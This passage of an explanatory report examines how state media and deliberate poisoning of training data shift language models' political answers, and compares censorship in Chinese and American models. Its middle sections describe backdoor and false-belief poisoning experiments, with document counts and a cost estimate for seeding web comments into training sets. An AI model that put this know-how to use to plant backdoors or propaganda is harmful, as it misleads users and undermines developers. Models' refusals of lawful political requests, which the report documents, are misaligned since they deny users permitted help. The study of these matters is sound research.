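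Other researchers had already found that chatbots' political answers vary with the language of the question. Zhou and Zhang (2024) asked GPT models about Chinese and American politics in English and simplified Chinese, and found the answers less consistent on Chinese politics. The referee who had objected to the Llama experiment cited their work when questioning the *Nature* paper's originality, and thought its main finding was largely to be expected from how language models are trained. But the earlier research makes that finding more credible, since different teams using different questions had found similar gaps. Waight and colleagues add an attempt to trace the cause of these gaps.

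### Attitudes that come with a language

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do. A model trained on both groups' writing would then describe China more favorably in Chinese, even if the government had never scripted an article. This is probably the most serious alternative explanation for the results of the fourth and fifth studies, and the researchers describe ruling it out as their main task.

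Their experiment with Llama offers a partial reply, since scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text. The sixth study offers a better one by looking beyond China. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus about each country in its own language and in English, using about 134 questions per country. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

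In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, such as Denmark and Estonia, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. Fondness for one's own country is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it should have made answers in Danish favour Denmark too.

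This is still a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from Denmark in many other ways. They are often poorer, and some of their languages have little text online, which could make a model's answers less reliable. Waight and colleagues ran several checks:

- They asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so the models weren't simply kinder about everything in the languages of less free countries. Those languages did produce somewhat more favourable answers about China.
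- They replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the language of comparison. The results held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese.
- They replaced the press freedom index with five measures from V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions. Most gave similar results, though the one for a government's technical ability to censor the internet had a weaker relationship with the answers.

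The V-Dem check matters because the press freedom index also covers journalists' safety and economic conditions, which are distinct from government control of what they write. Differences between countries were much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with Claude, which the researchers attribute to its tendency not to judge political figures.

These checks rule out several simple explanations, but they can't show that training data caused the pattern. The study didn't measure how much state media was in the models' training data for each language. It also groups together countries with very different media. India and Turkmenistan are both in the index's worst category, but India has a large private press, while the state runs nearly all of Turkmenistan's media. The same process is unlikely to explain the answers in both Hindi and Turkmen.

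A model may also adapt its answers to the apparent user. A question in Turkmen probably comes from someone in Turkmenistan, and a model that has learned to avoid giving offence might soften its criticism of the government there. It might soften criticism of the Danish government less when answering a Dane, if its training text suggests that Danes criticise their government freely. Researchers could test this by asking the same question in English and mentioning that the user lives in Turkmenistan. If the answer became as favourable as the Turkmen one, adaptation to the user would explain the result better than the slant of Turkmen training text.

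### Newer models and other institutions

The main tests used models that were old by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the memorisation, Chinese–English and 37-country studies on the newest models then available. They report that the results held. Readers can explore the data from all six studies on Waight, Yang and colleagues' companion site, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*.

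The pattern therefore seems to hold in newer models too. But like the original 37-country study, the replication shows only a correlation and doesn't make its cause any clearer.

Official text other than propaganda could also have this effect. The vaccine schedules that health ministries publish to inform parents, for example, seem to influence models in much the same way as state media might. In their supplement, Waight and colleagues report asking three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines, concentrating on recommendations that differ from the American ones. GPT-4o gave a country's own recommendation about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and almost 17% of the time when 98% did.

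The most common answer in any language was the American schedule, partly because many countries recommend the same ages. This gives some support to an objection from the blog flyingpenguin, which argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. English answers aren't a neutral standard, and the Chinese–English comparison can't show which answer is more accurate. The researchers would probably accept much of this, since they say their argument applies to any institution that can put enough of its own text on the web. The objection doesn't undermine the Llama experiment, because that experiment compared kinds of Chinese text with each other.

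In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Waight, Yang and colleagues say their research explains "part of why" a model's political answers differ between languages. This claim is reasonable, because the Llama experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, and the other studies make it likely that this has happened in commercial models. How much of the difference state media explains is unknown. The researchers also believe that the influence so far has been an unintentional by-product of governments' efforts to persuade human readers.

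A more direct test would remove state media from training data instead of adding it. Waight and colleagues considered training many models from scratch on different mixtures of text, but found it too expensive. Small models would cost far less, and CulturaX is public. Researchers could train one small model on all of its Chinese text and another on the same text without the 3.1 million matching documents, then give both the same assistant training. If the two models answered questions about Chinese politics similarly, the slant would have to come mainly from the rest of the Chinese web, including any gaps left by censorship.

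## How much planted text would a deliberate attack on training data need?

The amount depends mainly on the attacker's aim. About 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Changing how a model answers all users on a disputed subject is much harder. Experiments so far suggest this takes thousands of documents for each claim, or a large share of the model's training text on the subject, and that post-training may then remove most of the effect.

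In the dispute over Brenik, a Karsian contractor could try to plant a backdoor in a model or shift its answers generally. A backdoor might make the model answer with gibberish, but only when a question contained the trigger. A general shift would make the model tell any student who asked that the town had voted to join Karsia. Propagandists mostly want the general shift, because ordinary users have no reason to type an attacker's trigger. But the experiments that needed the least planted text nearly all tested backdoors.

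### Early experiments

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could. One of the two weaknesses they found was that some image datasets were only lists of web addresses, so anyone who bought a lapsed domain on the list could change what later users downloaded. In two of these datasets, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images.

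The other weakness was in Wikipedia, which regularly publishes downloadable copies of all its articles. A false edit can end up in a copy even if editors remove it soon afterwards. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and that editions in other languages were generally more exposed. They acknowledged that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans would probably keep a real attacker below that figure. They also found no signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains against the two image datasets they checked. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

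In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text still had an effect after a model had been trained to act as an assistant. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1% were planted. They tried three backdoors, intended to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its own instructions or comply with harmful requests. They also tried, without any trigger, to make the model favour one product over a competitor or get a factual comparison wrong.

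Every effect except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. One 7-billion-parameter model, for example, told users that Texas was slightly smaller than California. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the training text was planted. The researchers tried lower rates only with this backdoor, so it is unknown whether general shifts would also survive at that rate.

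For a general shift, 0.1% is a lot of text. It comes to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each of the researchers' 100 comparisons. They argued that an attacker could reach this level through Wikipedia alone, since Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their training data and altering 6.5% of it would affect about 0.27% of the total. In Dolma 3, the newer training set that Graf and colleagues examined, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents. The same calculation gives about 0.004%, although shares of documents and shares of tokens aren't strictly comparable.

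### The 250-document result

Planting a simple backdoor takes a roughly constant number of documents, not a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models aren't harder to poison this way even though they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave each 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

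The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents but not with 100. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, about 20 times the share, but worked about equally well in both.

The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share. They also tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching attack needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

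The figure of 250 may not apply to other attacks, because it comes from one simple behaviour that the researchers measured before any post-training. They say that more complex behaviours may need more examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour. After full post-training, 2,500 planted documents among 100 billion tokens had an effect on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. The effect was far stronger when 0.1% of the text was planted.

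### Why the number stays nearly constant

Souly and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text around the planted documents. A model may also need a certain number of separate updates on planted text. Training adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of documents, and when the researchers put more planted examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. If 250 planted documents are scattered through a huge training set, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so the model gets close to 250 separate updates on planted text, however much clean text comes between them.

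Model size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained their two smallest model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and this made little difference to the backdoor. The most likely reason is that the model could learn almost nothing about the trigger from the clean text. If a string of characters appears only in planted documents, no other document contains an example of what should come after it.

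Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching model this way, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each doubling of training lowered it by about the same amount. The speed of the decline also varied with how the planted examples had been mixed into the data, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

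### Political claims have competition

A claim about a border or a war is different, because other people write about the same subject. Suppose that some passages in the training data say Brenik voted to join Karsia and others say no vote took place. A model that did nothing but learn the frequencies in its training text would give the planted version a probability of about

*p* / (*p* + *c*)

where *p* is the number of planted passages and *c* is the number that contradict them. With 250 planted passages against 10 honest ones, the planted version gets 96%. Against 25,000 honest ones, it gets 1%. If the training set doubles in size and honest coverage of Brenik doubles with it, the contractor has to double his output to keep up. With a rare trigger, *c* is close to zero however large the training set becomes.

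Real models do more than count. They generalise from related facts, and developers give some sources more weight than others. But the best experiment on competing text fits the formula fairly well. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The texts imitated news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other styles. In each run, the researchers changed the share of texts that gave a false answer:

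| Share of texts giving the false answer | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, reaching about 64% in the largest model |

Typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, the share of false answers was roughly in line with the share of false text. In the detailed results, only the two highest shares of false text changed more than 55% of the answers, although the paper's abstract reports that effect for shares of 50% to 100%.

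Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the models' original pretraining data presumably contained far more correct text about the common facts. The amounts of correct and false text explain this finding less well than the others, so text used late in training may have more effect than text used earlier.

A model often kept its original answer through a long stretch of training, then switched abruptly to the false one between one saved version and the next. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, that is fewer than 80 short passages for each fact, so very little text is needed when the model is trained on nothing else.

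The scoring may exaggerate how sudden the switch is, because it records only which of two answers the model prefers, and that preference can weaken for a long time before the answer changes. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, saw this when they trained models on false statements about capital cities. In their smallest model, some facts still passed a direct test after a moderate amount of false training, but the model's preference for the true capital had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which left it almost indifferent. A developer who tests only for right and wrong answers could miss a model that is close to switching.

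Churina and colleagues also asked their questions in Russian, though the false texts were in English. The models gave fewer correct answers in Russian too, but they tended to give unclear answers rather than repeat the planted one. A campaign in one language may therefore make models less accurate in another without getting them to repeat its claims.

### How many documents a claim needs

No experiment has shown that 250 articles can plant a narrative in any given model, though people often repeat the figure as if one had. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor and didn't test beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how deeply models accept false facts, found that implanting one by fine-tuning usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents (one to five million tokens), or 8 to 40 times as many documents as the backdoor needed. Implausible claims needed more text and more varied text. For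 one especially implausible claim, measured belief was 80% with 40,000 different documents, but 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead.

A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), generated 10,000 documents for each of the 25 false facts in its main fine-tuning tests. The researchers chose that number and did not measure the minimum needed, but it suggests what scale people in this field consider appropriate. In both studies, the planted text came after the model's original pretraining. The same text scattered through pretraining might well have less effect.

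An attacker can still plant a narrative with very few documents if the model trains on little else at the time. Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers put 100 passages from the posts into a short additional training run, where they made up 1.76% of the text. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

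In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that never mentioned arson. The number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12 across the three training runs. Fewer than half of the false answers gave the figure of 183, and some gave much smaller numbers, such as 13. The models learned the general story of mass arson more reliably than its details, and the general story is probably enough for a propagandist's purposes.

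The result doesn't carry over to ordinary pretraining, because the additional run contained only 256,000 tokens. An attacker would need about 4.6 billion tokens to make up 1.76% of the data that Souly and colleagues gave their largest model. The bushfire experiment has the same limitation as the one in which Waight and colleagues added Chinese state news near the end of training. An outside attacker can't normally choose when the model is trained on the planted text or what else it is trained on around that time.

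A government is therefore most likely to succeed on subjects such as Brenik, where it may supply most of the text, and in languages with little other text online.

### Getting the text into the training data

All the experiments so far put the planted text directly into the training data, but a real attacker has to get it there through the web. Graf and colleagues reached their estimate that about 0.13% of pages would carry a planted comment into a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

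P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

One study found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments planted on those pages remained after software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Together, these rates suggest that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of all the pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

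For 250 planted documents to survive at that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. About 6,300 would end in a posted comment, which is a small number for a spam operation.

The estimate assumes conditions that favor the attacker. By the researchers' count, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments before a crawler arrived. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, for ethical reasons, so nobody knows how many comments would remain.

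The comparison with 250 documents is also weaker than it looks because the simulated comments were much shorter. They averaged 37.5 words, while the planted documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If 250 comments survived, they would contain fewer than 10,000 words in total. Nobody has shown that so little text can create a backdoor, and the experiments on beliefs used far more.

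States need comment sections less than most attackers do, because they can publish on their own sites. If Common Crawl already collects a state news agency's pages, the text only has to get through extraction and filtering. Producing enough text is therefore less of an obstacle for a government than for an individual, but the agency still has to compete with everyone else who writes about the subject.

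### What post-training leaves behind

Graf and colleagues tested how far planted text favouring one company over a competitor could shift a model's preferences, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. After training, they checked which company the model preferred in 20 questions it hadn't seen. A model trained without the planted text chose the favoured company slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that share for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on roughly 52 billion tokens.

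| Planted share of training text | Approximate amount | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 tokens | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million tokens | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million tokens | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The first row is roughly comparable to the backdoor experiment, since its 520,000 tokens are only slightly more than the 420,000 in 250 of that experiment's documents. In the backdoor experiment, that much text reliably made a model ten times larger than the one in the first row produce gibberish after a trigger. In the first row, a similar amount moved an ordinary preference by 11 points, and by about two after the model had been trained as an assistant. With so few questions, a difference of two or three points is hard to tell from chance.

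Planting a hundred times as much text added less than eight points to the shift after pretraining and made almost no difference after post-training. An attacker who had already planted the amount in the first row would gain surprisingly little by publishing more of the same.

Post-training removed more of this bias from the larger models, but Zhang and colleagues found that at least one backdoor, which made the model repeat its instructions, worked better as models grew. Competing text may also explain this contrast. Post-training includes many ordinary questions with balanced answers, and a larger model may generalize from them more widely, for instance to questions about cars or vaccines. But those examples never contain the trigger, so training on them would do little to change how the model responds to it.

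This explanation is a guess, and there is evidence that general shifts can survive in larger models. Zhang and colleagues still saw a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the text planted. Both their planted texts and those behind the figures in the table were written as conversations between a user and an assistant, so the format doesn't explain the difference. Researchers would need to run the same test on larger models to settle the question. Results from brand comparisons may also not carry over to political topics, because a developer's post-training might explicitly cover a famous territorial dispute but not an obscure one.

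### Is full retraining the only cure?

Experiments with backdoors give more reason to think that developers can remove a planted text's effects without the full retraining that DFRLab considers necessary. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary safety training eliminated the harmful-request backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on examples of the correct behaviour. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, somewhat longer fine-tuning of the same kind reduced it to nearly zero.

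Those examples targeted the planted behaviour, so the researchers already knew what they were trying to remove. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor exists can't target it. Retraining from scratch has a similar problem, since the new model will learn the same behaviour unless someone first finds and removes the planted text.

Planted claims are easier to correct in one respect, because anyone can ask about them. Tian and Rizoiu tested two ways of repairing models that had learned false capitals. Further training on text that didn't mention the countries didn't help. In one test, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct statements worked much better, and the models then preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons.

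The correction sometimes failed to carry over to a different task. The researchers also tested the models with a guessing game, in which a simple program tried to pick a country's capital from eight cities using only a model's answers to true-or-false questions. After the correction, the program picked the right city 10.8% of the time with models whose training had *replaced* true statements with false ones, slightly worse than random guessing. It picked the right city 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same correction but had never learned the false capitals.

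The damage was much smaller when the researchers had added the false statements and left the true ones in place. After the correction, the program picked the right city 82.7% of the time. This version is closer to a real attack, since a propagandist can add pages to the web but usually can't delete other people's. The experiment used a single model and simple facts, so it is thin evidence about political narratives, but it does suggest that a developer who finds a planted claim can undo most of the harm by training on accurate text. The developer should then check the model's summaries and advice on the subject, as well as its answer to the direct question.

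## Which political narratives come built into foreign models?

Chinese models come with the Chinese government's positions on subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and refuse or sidestep many questions about Chinese politics. American models are also cautious about China, but less so. The main comparisons leave out Russian models.

A contractor who plants text for a model to train on has to get it past the developer's filters, and post-training may then remove most of its effect. A government that can give the developer orders avoids both problems, because it can influence the training text, the post-training, and the app's instructions and filters. Someone who downloads the model's weights (its learned parameters) no longer has the app's instructions and filters, but still gets whatever the training put in.

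### What Chinese law asks of an answer

The Chinese central government set the basic rules for generative AI services in its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers that find illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that researches Asia.

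A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets numerical thresholds for these duties. It comes from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, and took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Developers must sample each website or dataset and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. Many of these risks are not political, but ChinaTalk's explainer, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, describes political censorship as the rules' bottom line.

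The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore probably can't reach 90% just by adding a filter to its app, and has to train the model itself to comply. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model's weights, in any country, gets the results of that training.

The standard also limits refusals. A model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and CEIAS reports that it may wrongly refuse at most 5% of harmless test questions. A developer that can neither allow criticism nor refuse too often has a good reason to teach the model an approved answer. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes such a change in DeepSeek-R1. The original version explored sensitive questions at length, while the version released in May 2025 often gave short template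 replies that read like Party statements. The standard had not yet taken effect, but a technical document with similar requirements had existed since February 2024.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could legally train a different model for users abroad. Maintaining two models costs more, which is probably the main reason rules written for Chinese users affect people elsewhere.

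### Refusal, omission, falsehood and framing

Liu Xiaobo called for an end to single-party rule in China, won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in custody in 2017. A model can keep a user from learning this, or from taking it seriously, in several ways:

| Kind of answer | Reply to "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" | What the user is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't discuss this subject. | That the model is withholding something |
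| Omission | He was a literary critic who taught in Beijing. | Nothing |
| False statement | He was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. | The error, but only after checking |
| Framing | He was a convicted criminal, and his Nobel Prize was an insult to China's courts. | The hostile tone, perhaps |

Pan and Xu quote the false statement from a Chinese model in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026); the other three replies are invented. They count the statement as a sign of censorship because it withholds the correct information, but the model's training data may have lacked the facts about Liu, because censors had removed most mentions of him from the Chinese web long before anyone trained a model on it.

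When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it is easier to rule out ignorance as the reason for an omission. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers. They found few outright refusals, but sensitive material in the reasoning was often missing from the answer or reworded, especially when the question mentioned the Chinese government or included a call to action.

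False statements can also follow the official line closely. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that one of DeepSeek's open models said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it said there was.

### How Chinese models differ from others

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. In Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models did no worse than the American ones.

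The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, such as information about top leaders that the government publicises. This is good evidence that the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions. The model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but one model isn't enough to establish it, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't show causation.

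Pan and Xu took their topics from posts that China had censored, Wikipedia pages it had blocked and reports by Human Rights Watch, so the 60% figure doesn't mean that Chinese chatbots refuse most political questions. The researchers also wrote the questions in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year.

A newer experiment isolates the effect of asking about China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests about Chinese cities, compared with 24.0% when the same requests concerned a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they concerned invented cities. Kimi, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian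 city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research similarly found that censors on Chinese social media left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective than the censors, however, since they refused 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the models, when asked to classify such requests, correctly recognised 95.2% as not involving mobilisation, so mistaking criticism for mobilisation doesn't explain the refusals.

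Liu and colleagues found clear evidence that Chinese models treat China differently, but much weaker evidence that they are more reluctant about political requests in general. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in reluctance between the Chinese models and the others was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out.

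### Government tests and the effect of language

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported that DeepSeek's echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the questions came from a set chosen for political sensitivity. The ratio also doesn't show how common such answers were, and they may have been rare even from DeepSeek's models.

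In its next test, published in December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese-language rate was about the same as for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores can't be compared with the September ones because CAISI had added questions. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered matters such as capability and cost, but not political narratives.

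CAISI has an obvious interest in the result. Its announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But its findings fit those of Pan and Xu, who had no government mandate. CAISI's findings give less support to the claim by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that alignment with the Party is deepening "with every new model". Kimi K2 Thinking scored no higher in Chinese than a DeepSeek model released about six months earlier.

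In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders describes putting more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and getting nearly the same refusals and official positions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. One possible reason is that it tested finished chatbots, whose filters and instructions can work in any language. CAISI, by contrast, has run later Chinese models on its own servers, without the developer's app. Filters can't fully explain the similarity between languages, though. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 persisted across languages and passed to models derived from it, which points to training.

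Language also changes the form of censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their requests in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their answers, for example by giving heavily qualified advice, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) supports this point, as its reviewers found four different ways of handling the same sensitive questions in 128 Chinese-language answers from four models.

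### Answers about other countries

Chinese models sometimes give Beijing's official positions when answering questions that aren't about China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with a sentence about Australia, then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

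The subject of the question mattered more than the country. Questions about food and geography caused few problems, except with Taiwan, where even a question about the national cuisine could prompt the claim that the island belongs to China. On the ten worst topics, which included Taiwan policy and the treatment of political opposition, material about China displaced much of the answer 24% of the time in English and 59% in Mandarin. GLM-5's rate rose from 8% in English to 62% in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both languages.

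Across all 40 topics, the English rate was only about 10% (551 of 5,760 answers). CEIAS asked each question once and used Claude to score the replies. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. CEIAS didn't test any non-Chinese models for comparison, though it seems unlikely that one would answer a question about Australia by praising the Chinese Communist Party.

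The same tendency probably explains why DeepSeek gave Beijing's position when NewsGuard asked about Bucha. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes a similar test by Estonian intelligence, in which DeepSeek was vague about the atrocities and volunteered that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Such an answer can serve Russia's interests even if the developer only meant to stay close to Chinese foreign policy.

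The latest comparison suggests the slant now appears in English answers too. The companion site to the study by Waight and colleagues ranks nine current models by how favourably they answer questions about China. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the most favourable answers in both Chinese and English. As in the original study, a language model judged which of two answers was more favourable. The Bradley-Terry statistical method then turned many such judgements into a score, much like a chess rating. Some of DeepSeek's English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

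*Cross-Model Audit*, the page with the ranking, points out that a model that favours China in both Chinese and English shows little difference between the two. A test that only compares a model's answers across the two languages could therefore give DeepSeek V4 Pro a better result than a less slanted model.

### American and Russian models

The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also treated China differently, refusing 22.9% of requests set there and none of those set in a foreign democracy. Protecting the user is a plausible explanation, because organising a protest campaign is far more dangerous in China than in Canada. The refusals fit this explanation fairly well, since the models mostly refused requests to organise people, especially against the government, and hardly ever refused to help someone express an opinion.

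The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) summarises research in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic ones. It attributes this to both training data and safety measures. Not all American models behave alike. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving these claims but only 70% of harmless requests on other political subjects, so it was cautious about politics but not protective of China.

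Separating political censorship from ordinary safety training is difficult for any model. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) rewrote sensitive prompts to ask simply whether the model could discuss the topic. They counted any remaining refusal as censorship, and most of their seven models, which were largely American, refused at least sometimes. This test seems to count too much as censorship, because a badly tuned safety filter could also react to a word in the topic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* varied the severity of the wording. Chinese models refused even the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more extreme. The Chinese models' pattern looks much more like censorship of a subject.

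American companies have also intervened in their models' political answers directly:

- **Gemini.** In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it had drawn racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for cases where this was wrong. Later that year it also had Gemini refuse many questions about elections.
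- **Grok.** In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns its developer xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called this the result of an unauthorised change to the instructions, and started publishing them.

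Gemini's historical images were a kind of false statement, and it refused to answer questions about elections. The instruction about Musk and Trump would have caused omissions. None of these interventions is known to have followed a government order, but a foreign user would have had as little warning of them as of Chinese censorship. The US government has begun to set its own conditions. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. The order doesn't restrict what companies offer the public, so it is much weaker than China's rules.

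Russian developers face stronger pressure. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison, and the state owns a majority of Sber, the bank that makes the GigaChat model. But Pan and Xu, Liu and colleagues, and CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation didn't test GigaChat or its main rival, YandexGPT, so they provide no Russian rates to compare with the Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt by setting the same petition in Moscow, Beijing and Ottawa.

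### What counts as neutral

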